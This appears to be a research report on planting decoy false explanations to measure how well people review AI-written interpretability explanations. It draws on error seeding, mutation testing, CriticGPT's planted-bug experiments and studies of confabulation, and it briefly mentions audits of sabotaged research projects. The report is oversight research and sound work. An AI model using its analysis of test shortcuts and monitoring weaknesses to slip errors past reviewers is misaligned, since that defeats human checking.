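The examiners made no false matches or false exclusions, but they recognised only 26% of the different-gun pairs as different. Neuman and colleagues reasonably don't count inconclusive answers as errors, because some bullets carry too few marks for a firm conclusion and the team had deliberately made many of the cases hard. However, an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would also make no errors, so the absence of errors can't be interpreted without the rest of the table. Each answer was also the agreed opinion of two examiners, so the results test the laboratory's procedure more than any individual.

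Explanation reviewers should be able to answer "unsure", since there is sometimes too little evidence about a feature to decide. The organiser should report those answers separately for decoys and true explanations. If reviewers are unsure about 60% of decoys and 10% of true explanations, they are noticing a difference between the two even when they don't reject the decoys.

### Consent and fair scoring

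All these schemes involve some deception, which they make acceptable by disclosing everything except which items are tests. The 14 radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study gave written consent before the researchers inserted any mammograms. Airport screeners know that the system monitors their detection, and Houston's analysts know about the mock cases. Explanation reviewers could agree in advance to receive decoys, and they could be told who will see their results and what the results can affect.

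Individual scores should be treated with more caution than group results. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 70% of decoys in the long run. If each receives 20 decoys, their scores will differ by four or more over a fifth of the time, so one might score 12 and the other 16 by luck. It would be unfair to retrain the first and praise the second. A random draw can also give one reviewer more of the hard decoys. The organiser should report the catch rate only for the whole group until each person has seen enough decoys, based on the sample-size calculations in a later section.

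### Feedback after a test

Threat image projection gives immediate feedback, so screeners can learn from a miss while they still remember the image. But Buser and colleagues point out that a screener who learns from the system that a bag contains no fictional weapon may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Reviewers could make the same mistake by assuming that an explanation is true once they learn it isn't a decoy.

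Feedback can also affect how cautious people are. Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect in studies that gave feedback after every decision, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Feedback on planted targets alone may have the opposite effect, since it reminds people that targets exist. Becker and colleagues recommend it, but their evidence is weak. Students who received it were more accurate on average (75% compared with 68%), but that average includes a block of trials in which nobody received feedback. The planted targets didn't help them significantly more than they helped students who received no feedback.

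Showing reviewers their missed decoys at the end of each batch seems a reasonable compromise. They would still learn from their mistakes, but would not find out during the batch which explanations were real. Caruso and colleagues found no larger prevalence effect with feedback after each block of trials, although all of that evidence came from one publication.

### Keeping planted items out of the record

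A mock case could do real harm if it entered a police database. Houston's team prevents this differently for each kind of evidence:

- For fingerprints, staff volunteers' prints are in the local database under false names. The team invents only property and other nonviolent crimes, because examiners search only the local database for those.
- For DNA, analysts must check unknown profiles against an internal list that includes staff and purchased samples. A match on that list keeps the profile out of the national database.
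- For firearms, the police normally enter cartridge cases into a national ballistics network before sending them to the laboratory. The team skips this step and copies only the packaging.

These measures keep the planted item out of the permanent record, which is safer than relying on someone to delete it later. Evans and colleagues did the same with their planted mammograms. They used fictitious names and identification numbers, blocked official reports, and told radiologists about a planted case only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it.

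The organiser also has to keep track of which items are planted. Houston's team marked some bullets with ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, so that examiners wouldn't see it. The ink rubbed off some bullets, and others were never marked, so nobody could establish the right answer for 12 comparisons, and Neuman and colleagues had to exclude them.

In explanation review, the software could store the list of decoys separately and block their publication, even if a reviewer approves them. Otherwise a decoy could end up on a site such as Neuronpedia or in the training data for the next AI explainer. The real explanation that the decoy replaced still needs review, just as the airport screener must check the bag again. A different reviewer should do it, because the first has already read a false account of the same feature and may be anchored by it.

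## Seeded bugs in code review

Airports and crime laboratories plant items to check their staff's work. Software engineers have also planted faults in a program to estimate how many real ones are left. If the same calculation worked for AI explanations, an organiser could plant false explanations to estimate how many other false ones the reviewers had approved.

### Estimating the faults that remain

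Harlan Mills proposed the method, known as error seeding, in a 1972 IBM report, according to Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*. One member of a test team adds a known number of faults to a program, and the others look for faults without knowing which ones are planted. If planted and genuine faults are equally easy to find, the testers should find about the same share of each. With S planted faults, s of them found, and n genuine faults found,

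estimated genuine faults = nS/s

Suppose the team plants 20 faults, and the testers find 15 of them along with 30 genuine ones. They have found 75% of the planted faults, so the 30 genuine faults are presumably about 75% of all the genuine faults. The formula gives 30 × 20/15 = 40 genuine faults, which leaves 10 still to be found.

With only 20 planted faults, luck matters a lot. If the testers had found 17 of them, the estimate would be 35, and if they had found 13, it would be 46. The 95% confidence interval for a catch rate of 15 out of 20 runs from about 51% to 91%, which corresponds to between 33 and 59 genuine faults. Between 3 and 29 could therefore still be in the program. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to calculate proper confidence limits for Mills's method.

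*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, compares the method to a fish census, in which biologists tag some fish and later check how many fish in a new catch are tagged. The report also describes a version that needs no planted faults. Two people debug the same program separately, and the faults the first person finds serve as the tagged fish. In Pfleeger's example, one group finds 25 faults and another finds 30, with 15 in common. The first group found half of the second group's faults, so its 25 are presumably half of a total of 50.

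Two explanation reviewers could do the same, but only if they work independently. If both read the AI explanation first and overlook the same mismatches, the false explanations they catch will overlap too much, and the estimate will be too low. Looking for different kinds of error will reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

### When planted faults are easier to find

Suppose the testers in the first example find 75% of the planted faults but only 50% of the genuine ones. Their 30 genuine faults are then half of 60, and 30 remain, three times as many as the formula suggests. On average, the formula gives roughly

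true number of genuine faults × (catch rate for genuine faults / catch rate for planted faults)

The Air Force report suggests sorting faults by difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group. But in its example the second debugger finds none of the hard faults, so the method gives no estimate for the faults an engineer would worry about most. An engineer could estimate their number by assuming what share of all faults are hard, but someone would have to know that share. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) advises against putting much trust in any estimate of remaining faults, though it says an estimate with known weaknesses is better than a guess.

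*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared how often AI reviewers miss real and planted bugs. Twelve language models judged small hardware designs without running them. For 42 of the designs, one version had a real bug, written by an AI code generator, and another had a planted bug, such as a swapped operator. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504.

If each review is treated as a separate fault, Mills's formula gives 476 × 504/495, or about 485 real bugs. This is 4% below the true figure of 504, but it implies that the models missed about 9 real bugs, when they missed 28. A small difference between the catch rates for seeded and real bugs can therefore cause a large error in the estimate of how many bugs remain, especially when reviewers catch nearly everything.

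Mahmud suggests that a planted bug stands out because it changes one visible symbol, while an AI-written bug sits in code that was generated to look right. A planted false explanation made by swapping one word could stand out for the same reason.

Even among planted bugs, some kinds are easier to find than others. In experiments described in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, every time. For bugs that required specialist knowledge, AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. An organiser who planted only textbook bugs would have found that s equalled S and calculated from the formula that the program had no remaining faults.

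### Mutation testing

Mutation testing plants faults automatically, usually to assess a set of automated tests. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test gives a different result on a mutant than on the original, it has "killed" the mutant. The share of mutants killed measures how thorough the tests are.

For example, a shop might offer free delivery when total > 50. A mutant changes this to total >= 50. Tests with orders of 40 and 60 give the same results for both versions, so the mutant survives and the programmer knows to add a test with an order of exactly 50. But if all prices are whole numbers, a mutant with total >= 51 behaves exactly like the original, and no test can kill it. Such "equivalent mutants" make the tests look worse than they are, just as a decoy that happens to be true makes a reviewer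 look worse.

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues compared about 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each real fault, they took the tests that had missed it and added one that exposed it. They counted the fault as coupled to the mutants if the new test also detected at least one mutant that the earlier tests had missed, which happened for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed better rules for making mutants. In one of these faults, a programmer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. For the remaining 17%, the researchers could not think of a suitable rule.

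The 73% is probably inflated, because many of the new tests ran code that the old tests had never reached, and almost any such test will kill some mutants. Of the new tests that reached new code, 94% killed an extra mutant, compared with 59% of those that didn't.

A later study at Google, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), found that the mutants its developers saw were coupled with real faults, and that seeing them led developers to write more and better tests. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024), mutants from four earlier tools detected between 40.1% and 66.9% of real bugs, and the best methods using language models detected a larger share than any of the four. This suggests a language model might also write more realistic decoys than a fixed rule would.

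These results mostly concern automated tests, which only have to produce a different output to detect a fault. A person has to notice the fault, and a swapped operator that a test catches easily may be hard to see in a long formula. The method of planting also matters. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, 2005) found that automatically generated mutants were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. The results also may not carry over to other systems. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, 2025) reports that earlier research had not systematically checked how well mutants represent real faults in deep-learning systems.

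### OpenAI's critic experiment

OpenAI used planted bugs to train and test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors could consult an AI critic while they worked, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs noticeably subtler.

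Contractors also reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. Raters then compared four reviews at a time without knowing who or what had written them. The raters knew what the bug was, and they scored each review on whether it identified that bug, missed anything serious, included trivial complaints or described problems that didn't exist.

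The experiment also used natural bugs, which were mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier rater had noticed. On inserted bugs, raters preferred the AI's reviews to the contractors' more than 80% of the time, and the AI caught substantially more of the bugs. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's reviews to those of unaided contractors 62.8% of the time. They preferred reviews that contractors wrote with CriticGPT to those of unaided contractors 60.4% of the time.

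OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes this last result as people with help outperforming those without it 60% of the time. This is a preference rate, where 50% would mean no difference, so it doesn't show that people with help found 60% more bugs.

CriticGPT's smaller lead on natural bugs may partly be due to its training, which used mostly inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that it learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The students in the letter-search experiment showed a similar pattern.

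The inserted bugs were also more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to catch. If planted faults were generally harder to catch than genuine ones, Mills's formula would overestimate how many genuine faults remain. But the natural set contained only bugs that somebody had already caught, which are likely to be the easier ones. The comparison therefore can't show whether the inserted bugs were harder to catch than the natural bugs everyone had missed, which are the ones an organiser most wants to know about.

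### Invented problems and pre-filled reviews

Contractors working alone invented the fewest problems, followed by contractors working with CriticGPT, then CriticGPT alone, and ChatGPT invented the most. The teams of contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone while inventing fewer problems. Reviews with more comments included more of the real bugs but also more invented problems. OpenAI acknowledges that people sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about invented problems.

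The teams worked in an AI-first order, in which the contractor opened a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added their own. Perhaps CriticGPT had found most of the problems, or perhaps contractors stopped looking once they had dealt with its list. A third group that wrote its own review before seeing CriticGPT's would have helped distinguish these explanations.

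Another test has the same problem. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read its comments and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without AI comments, a second person gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. CriticGPT clearly found some real errors, but the 24% figure covers only answers where it had reported a problem, and its comments may have influenced the ratings.

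The critics did not help significantly on a harder task with an objective answer. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a programming competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and they couldn't run either. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such hard problems correctly, so McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critics couldn't spot the bugs.

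### More recent code reviewers

A search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that measured how often people catch faults planted in AI-written code. In the closest study, by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors caught about half of the sabotaged research projects. Most recent work tests AI reviewers or measures how people respond to them.

OpenAI later trained a new reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT wasn't suitable for practical use. They chose to let the new reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. It commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and the code was revised after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written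 changes.

These percentages aren't catch rates, because an engineer might make an unnecessary change to satisfy the reviewer, and a bug that the reviewer misses leaves no comment to count. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on known issues, and it found fewer of them in AI-written code than in human-written code. But those issues had been found by an earlier AI reviewer and confirmed by people, so the test excluded anything the earlier reviewer had missed, a problem that planted faults avoid.

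Across 114 designs, Mahmud's models wrongly rejected 325 correct versions and missed only 59 bugs. Planted bugs did not reveal this tendency to reject correct designs, since the models did so at about the same rate in both conditions. This is another reason to include known true explanations alongside decoys.

Models sometimes rejected a faulty design without understanding the fault. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained only 41% of them. In 15 responses, a model gave a verdict and then reasoned its way to the opposite one. Asking for the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points in the three models tested this way. Review software could easily ask people for their evidence first too, but it's unclear whether this would help them.

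### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical journals have tested human reviewers on written arguments, which resemble explanations more than code does. In a 1998 trial at the *BMJ*, Fiona Godlee and colleagues planted eight weaknesses in a paper, and reviewers commented on an average of two.

Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) later planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. They recruited 607 *BMJ* reviewers, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, and that the average reviewer found between 2.58 and 3 of the nine major errors. At that rate, roughly 30%, three reviewers who missed errors independently would all miss about a third of them (0.7³ = 0.34).

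The figure may make the reviewers look worse than they were. A reviewer who finds two fatal errors has enough reason to reject a paper and may not bother to list the other seven. Similarly, someone who rejects an AI explanation after finding one mismatch may not list any others. Planting only one error in each decoy would make the catch rate easier to interpret.

### Code can be run

Engineers can usually settle a dispute about a bug by running the program, though tests are sometimes wrong. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly buggy designs worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models seemed to have missed. But once engineers agree on what a program should do, they can fix a bug and check that the test now passes.

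Reviewers can't run an AI-written explanation as they can run code. They can test its predictions on new passages, but they still have to decide how many mismatches make it false. They may also disagree about how to correct it. For example, "fractions" and "fractions that express an amount" both improve on "quantities in cooking recipes", and choosing between them takes more evidence.

This matters for Mills's formula, which assumes that every genuine fault the testers report is real. Suppose a reviewer rejects 15 of 20 decoys and 100 of 300 AI explanations. The formula would put the number of false AI explanations at 100 × 20/15, or about 133. But some of the 100 rejections will be false alarms. If the reviewer catches a share c of false explanations and wrongly rejects a share f of true ones, a better estimate is

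false explanations = (rejections − f × all explanations) / (c − f)

If c is 75% and f is 10%, the estimate is (100 − 30)/0.65, or about 108 false explanations. If f is 30%, the estimate is only about 22. A false alarm rate of 30% is realistic, because the experts in Kim and colleagues' study rejected between 25% and 45% of good explanations. An organiser who doesn't know the false alarm rate therefore can't tell whether about 7% or 44% of the AI explanations are false, even if the decoys are exactly as hard to catch as real errors.

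## Building false explanations that resemble real AI errors

Decoys should be about as hard to spot as real errors. An organiser can't guarantee this, but copying mistakes that AI explainers make is a better start than inventing false sentences.

### Errors in 50 Delphi explanations

Parkhamchuk and Payne calculated their 38% failure rate from a hand count. They compared Delphi's explanation of each of the first 50 features from one layer of Gemma-2-2B with a human-written one and found 19 failures.

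| Kind of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Described the input when the feature concerned the output | 7 | A description of the input for a feature that anticipates words about applications |
| False | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | An 89-word list of days and times, where 14 words would do |

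The three unclear explanations were technically correct, so only 16 of the 50 misled a reader about the feature. Two of those 16 were plainly false. An organiser who planted only plainly false explanations would be testing for the rarest kind of misleading error, and a reviewer who could catch only those would miss the other 14. These shares are rough because the sample has only 50 features. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of plainly false explanations is about 1% to 14%.

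The categories also overlap. "Quantities in cooking recipes" is both too broad for the fractions feature, because it covers the 200 grams, and too narrow, because it leaves out the drill bit.

### Explanations with the wrong scope

Early AI-written explanations of neurons already had errors of scope. OpenAI had GPT-4 explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the explanations with the highest automatic scores. The neurons activated on only 64% of the test phrases that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the cases where the neurons activated. One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

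Huang and colleagues show how such an explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "year 2000 and 2001". The scoring test used five passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. The error can show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If a share p of all passages do, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

which is about 0.5% when p is one in a thousand. The explanation is wrong about half of what it covers, and the test would almost never reveal it.

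These figures come from an early explainer applied to single neurons, so they don't measure current error rates. But *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* found that explanations of sparse autoencoder features also tend to be too broad.

Sometimes an explanation predicts poorly because the feature itself activates inconsistently on similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts resembling those that activate a feature, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activate it. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. In a blinded check that mixed in known matches and known mismatches, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from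 its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

So for about 6% of these features, the obvious explanation fits every passage shown but is far too broad. One known cause is absorption, in which, for example, a "math" feature stays off on algebra passages because a more specific "algebra" feature activates instead. An accurate explanation would be something like "mathematics, except algebra", but an explainer given only activating passages has no evidence of the exception.

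Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, describe a subtler case. A feature responded to the idiom "under someone's belt", and its explanation was "belt". Every activating passage contains that word, so a reviewer would probably approve. One of the paper's measures, clarity, exposes the problem. A language model writes texts from the explanation alone, and

clarity = |2p − 1|

where p is the chance that such a text activates the feature more strongly than a random text does. Texts about belts seldom contain the idiom, so clarity was low, while two measures based on naturally occurring text were high.

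### Correlates mistaken for causes

An explanation can predict when a component activates and still be wrong about what the component does. Huang and colleagues tested this by copying neuron activity from one prompt into another. If some neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. In most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the output about as much as neurons chosen at random, with a somewhat larger effect for numbers. This is weaker evidence against the explanations than it looks, because the researchers found no task in which changing any single neuron was enough, and the information may have been spread over hundreds of neurons.

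Similarly, a feature that seems to represent reasoning may only respond to words that often accompany it. Researchers often find "reasoning" features by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary text, but worked solutions also contain many phrases such as "let us" and "therefore". *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) inserted such tokens into text that contained no reasoning to test whether they were enough to activate the features. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that sparse autoencoders can favour simple correlates of reasoning over reasoning itself. A reviewer shown only worked solutions could not tell which of the two a feature responds to.

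### Confabulated details

The typical error of natural language autoencoders is confabulation, fluent text that contains invented details, such as a king the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from a set of explanations and compare them with the original passages. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about its details, and most of the false claims were still related to the passage. True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

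Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested publicly released autoencoders for four open models. They used a language model to split each explanation into separate claims and check them against the source text. Between 76.3% and 92.6% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation was right that the text gave someone's real name, but it contained three different wrong names.

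The same explanations were informative enough that a second model, given only the explanation, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. "Unsupported" also covers more than "false". A correct statement about what the model predicts will come next could count as unsupported, since the source stops before that point.

It is unclear whether training makes confabulation worse. Lek and colleagues found that it increased as their autoencoders got better at reconstructing activations, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate in Claude models. Newer methods reduce it. A different training signal lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims for Gemma-3-12B from 77.8% to 60.8%, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reports extensions that reduce false claims. Decoys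 modelled on this year's errors may therefore not resemble next year's.

With error rates this high, asking reviewers to accept or reject a whole explanation makes little sense. Even at the lowest rate, the source would support only two or three claims in an explanation of ten, so adding another false one would hardly matter. The organiser should present claims one at a time and make decoys from claims that the source clearly supports.

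### Recipes for decoys

Each kind of error suggests a way to make a decoy. All the examples below except the last are for the imaginary feature that responds only to fractions.

| Real error | Recipe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Widen a true explanation | "Fractions and percentages" |
| Too narrow | Add a condition | "Fractions in cooking recipes" |
| Neighbouring concept | Borrow a similar feature's explanation | "Decimal numbers" |
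| Correlate for cause | Name something that often appears nearby | "Units of measurement" |
| Wrong effect on output | Claim a plausible effect the feature lacks | "Makes the model write about cooking" |
| Confabulated detail | Change one specific | "Bob lent Alice a book" for "Alice lent Bob a book" |

Borrowing an explanation from a similar feature is probably the most convenient method. The organiser can find similar features by comparing their directions in the network's activity. The borrowed text already has the style of an AI explanation because an AI wrote it. But the two features may overlap so much that the explanation is true of both.

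*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) is the closest precedent for the last recipe. In it, a language model rewrote autoencoder explanations to change a set number of claims while keeping the grammar, tone, length and structure. Between 96% and 98% of the words stayed the same. An edit might change "trademark" to "copyright", for example.

Denamganaï also built simpler comparison texts by replacing words mechanically, which proved surprisingly difficult. The first version inserted words that were impossible according to the verbalizer. Choosing from its more plausible alternatives risked producing true statements. Words taken from other conversations avoided that problem, but they could be ungrammatical, appear in the current conversation by chance, or be synonyms of the words they replaced. Each of these problems needed its own filter. An organiser who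 wants hundreds of decoys is likely to have similar trouble with any automatic method.

### Two real errors as ready-made decoys

An organiser can also reuse mistakes that an AI explainer has already made, since these are realistic. The two plainly false explanations in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample are good candidates.

Delphi explained one feature as responding to the preposition "on", when it actually responds to nouns related to television. Presumably many of the activating passages contained phrases like "on television", which fit both explanations. New passages can separate them:

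| Passage | "On" predicts | Television nouns predict |
|---|---|---|
| We saw it on television | Active | Active |
| She left her keys on the table | Active | Inactive |
| He sold his old television | Inactive | Active |
| They drank a cup of tea | Inactive | Inactive |

Only the second and third passages help choose between the explanations. If the feature stays off for the keys and switches on for the old television, the "on" explanation is false. If it stays off for both, it may need the whole phrase. In that case neither explanation is right, and the organiser would have to correct the answer key before using the decoy.

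The other feature responds to tokens ending in "u", but Delphi's explanation was "short substrings". Language models have difficulty with such patterns because their input doesn't directly show the letters inside a token. Short tokens with other endings, such as "cat", should not activate the feature, while longer tokens ending in "u" should. The common word "you" would be a good test of the supposedly true explanation. If it doesn't activate the feature, the pattern must be narrower, perhaps only word fragments ending in "u".

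"Short substrings" is a flawed decoy because nearly every token is a short substring of something, so a reviewer could accept it as vague but defensible. The organiser could sharpen it to "tokens of at most three letters", which makes a definite prediction but no longer uses Delphi's exact words.

Real errors are slow to collect. At a rate of two plainly false explanations in 50, the organiser would have to check about 1,000 to find 40. The collection would also contain only errors that somebody has caught, a weakness it would share with OpenAI's natural bugs.

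### Proving that a decoy is false

Asking a language model for a false explanation doesn't guarantee one. Denamganaï used a separate model to check whether each rewritten account had changed in meaning. It confirmed a change in only 48% of the accounts meant to contain one altered claim, and in 75% of those meant to contain four. The checker seems fairly reliable, since it classified identical texts as the same 97.5% of the time.

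A decoy test could badly underrate reviewers if nobody checks that the decoys are false. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of false explanations and 10% of true ones, but only 48% of the supposed decoys are false. The reviewer would reject about 48% of the decoys (0.48 × 0.9 + 0.52 × 0.1) and would appear to miss more than half of the false explanations, when they actually miss 10%.

Changing an explanation's meaning doesn't prove that the result is false, because the new meaning might also be true. For a feature, the organiser needs inputs on which the true explanation and the decoy make different predictions, as in the television example. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent has a tool that could help find such inputs. The tool writes passages that should activate a feature, passages that shouldn't, matched pairs that differ in one element, and difficult cases designed to disprove the current hypothesis.

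A decoy made by widening or narrowing the true explanation is wrong only about the cases it adds or leaves out. If a feature responds to fractions, the decoy "fractions and percentages" can fail only on percentages, so the organiser should run ten or so passages containing percentages and confirm that the feature stays off. For the decoy "fractions in cooking recipes", the organiser should confirm that the feature switches on for fractions outside recipes.

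Patchy features need more care, because even the best explanation of a feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 will seem to fail half the time. Ten failures out of ten would still be strong evidence against a decoy, since an explanation as good as the true one would do that badly only about 0.1% of the time. Seven failures would be much weaker evidence, because such an explanation would fail seven or more times in about 17% of tests. Leaving these features out would simplify the test, but the decoys would then cover only features that respond reliably.

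A claim about output requires an intervention. Puri and colleagues turn a feature up to several strengths, let the model write, and have another model judge how often the claimed concept appears. If R₀ is the share of texts containing the concept with the feature switched off, and R is the highest share at any strength, then

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

or zero if R is below R₀. If the concept appears in 10% of texts with the feature off and in 55% at the best strength, the score is 0.5. A decoy about output should score near zero while the true explanation scores well above it. Picking the best of several strengths will push every score up a little by luck, so the organiser should also measure some unrelated features for comparison.

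For natural language autoencoders, the organiser can check a claim about the input against the input, but has no equivalent check for a claim such as "the model suspects that this is a test", the kind safety researchers care about most. For this reason, Denamganaï restricted the experiment to claims that could be checked against the conversation. A high catch rate on wrong names and topics would be weak evidence that reviewers can catch false claims about a model's intentions.

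### Grading decoys by difficulty

Once the organiser knows what a decoy predicts, its difficulty can be graded by how often it disagrees with the truth on the evidence the reviewer sees. The eight passages for the fractions feature contain ten numbers, eight in bold and two unmarked (the 2 eggs and the 200 grams). These are the numbers that each decoy gets wrong:

| Decoy | Bold numbers wrong | Unmarked numbers wrong | Total |
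|---|---|---|---|
| "The phrase 'so far'" | 8 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| "Quantities in cooking recipes" | 2 | 2 | 4 of 10 |
| "Fractions in cooking recipes" | 2 | 0 | 2 of 10 |
| "Numbers" | 0 | 2 | 2 of 10 |
| "Fractions and percentages" | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

Reviewers could not catch the last decoy from these passages, because the passages don't contain the evidence that it is false. Before using it, the organiser should either let reviewers test new text or add a passage with an unmarked percentage. Otherwise, it would be unfair to count a miss against the reviewer.

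The total is an imperfect measure of difficulty. "Fractions in cooking recipes" and "numbers" are each wrong about two numbers, but readers tend to look at bold words, so "numbers" is probably harder to catch. It makes sense to record the two kinds of disagreement separately.

Grades also help reveal a faulty test. Reviewers who check the evidence should catch a larger share of the easy decoys, which often disagree with it, than of the hard ones. If reviewers catch both equally well, they may be recognizing the decoys by something other than the evidence.

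### Decoys that give themselves away

The way a test is built can reveal its answers. In Chen's October 2026 study of Neuronpedia, a rule outscored the AI scorers, 0.979 to 0.838, by checking only whether the middle word was marked.

A second rule only counted marks, so it didn't depend on the reconstructed positions. Passages that should fail the test had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for those that should pass, and the rule scored 0.969. The current version of Delphi no longer centres its passages by default, but it always marks the same position in passages that should fail. A rule that used only that position scored 0.978.

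Wording can also reveal which explanations are decoys. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations in the collection that Huang and colleagues examined contained the phrase "related to". If an organiser wrote crisp decoys that never used it, a reviewer could accept every explanation containing the phrase without risk of accepting a decoy.

Chen gives a limit on how much such a clue can help. Let P be the distribution of the clue among decoys, and Q its distribution among true explanations. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the share of decoys and the share of true explanations that any rule based on the clue can pick out. For a clue with separate categories, it is

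TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over the categories x. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A rule that uses only the clue can't do better than

balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV)

If the rule rejects every explanation in some set of categories A, its catch rate is P(A) and its false alarm rate is Q(A), so its balanced accuracy is ½(1 + P(A) − Q(A)). The difference P(A) − Q(A) can't exceed TV, and it equals TV when A contains exactly the categories that are more common among decoys.

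Here is an example in which the clue is length:

| Length | Share of decoys | Share of true explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Long | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

The differences add up to 0.8, so TV is 0.4 and the limit is ½(1 + 0.4), or 0.7. A reviewer can reach this limit by rejecting every short explanation without looking at any passages. This catches 60% of the decoys and wrongly rejects 20% of the true explanations. On this batch, a balanced accuracy of 0.7 or less would not be evidence that a reviewer had checked anything.

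A test can contain a shortcut that nobody uses. Chen compared one scorer's results for 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages and on passages without the position clue. The two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, and the study didn't show that the clue had distorted the ranking. A decoy test with a leak may also give a fair result, but the organiser can't tell from the catch rate.

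The organiser can fix this by giving decoys and true explanations the same distribution of clues, which brings TV to zero and the limit to 0.5. For length, the organiser could pair each decoy with a true explanation of about the same length. Chen derived a fix of this kind for the marks in fuzzing tests but didn't build it. Matching on length alone isn't enough, because several clues together can reveal more than any one of them.

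A practical check is to train a simple text classifier to separate decoys from true explanations without seeing the passages. If it reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on explanations it wasn't trained on, TV is probably at least 0.3, because 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3. A score near 0.5 is reassuring but doesn't rule out clues that this classifier missed. With only 20 decoys, a score of 0.65 could easily be luck.

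### Shuffled explanations

The simplest control is to swap explanations between features. Chen did this with a scorer that predicts how strongly each token activates a feature. On passages without the position clue, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it used the right explanations, and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. Huang and colleagues had run a similar control on neurons. On a measure that combines their two accuracy figures and runs from 0 to 1, GPT-4's explanations scored 0.56 and randomly paired ones scored zero. In both studies, the scores depended on the content of the explanations.

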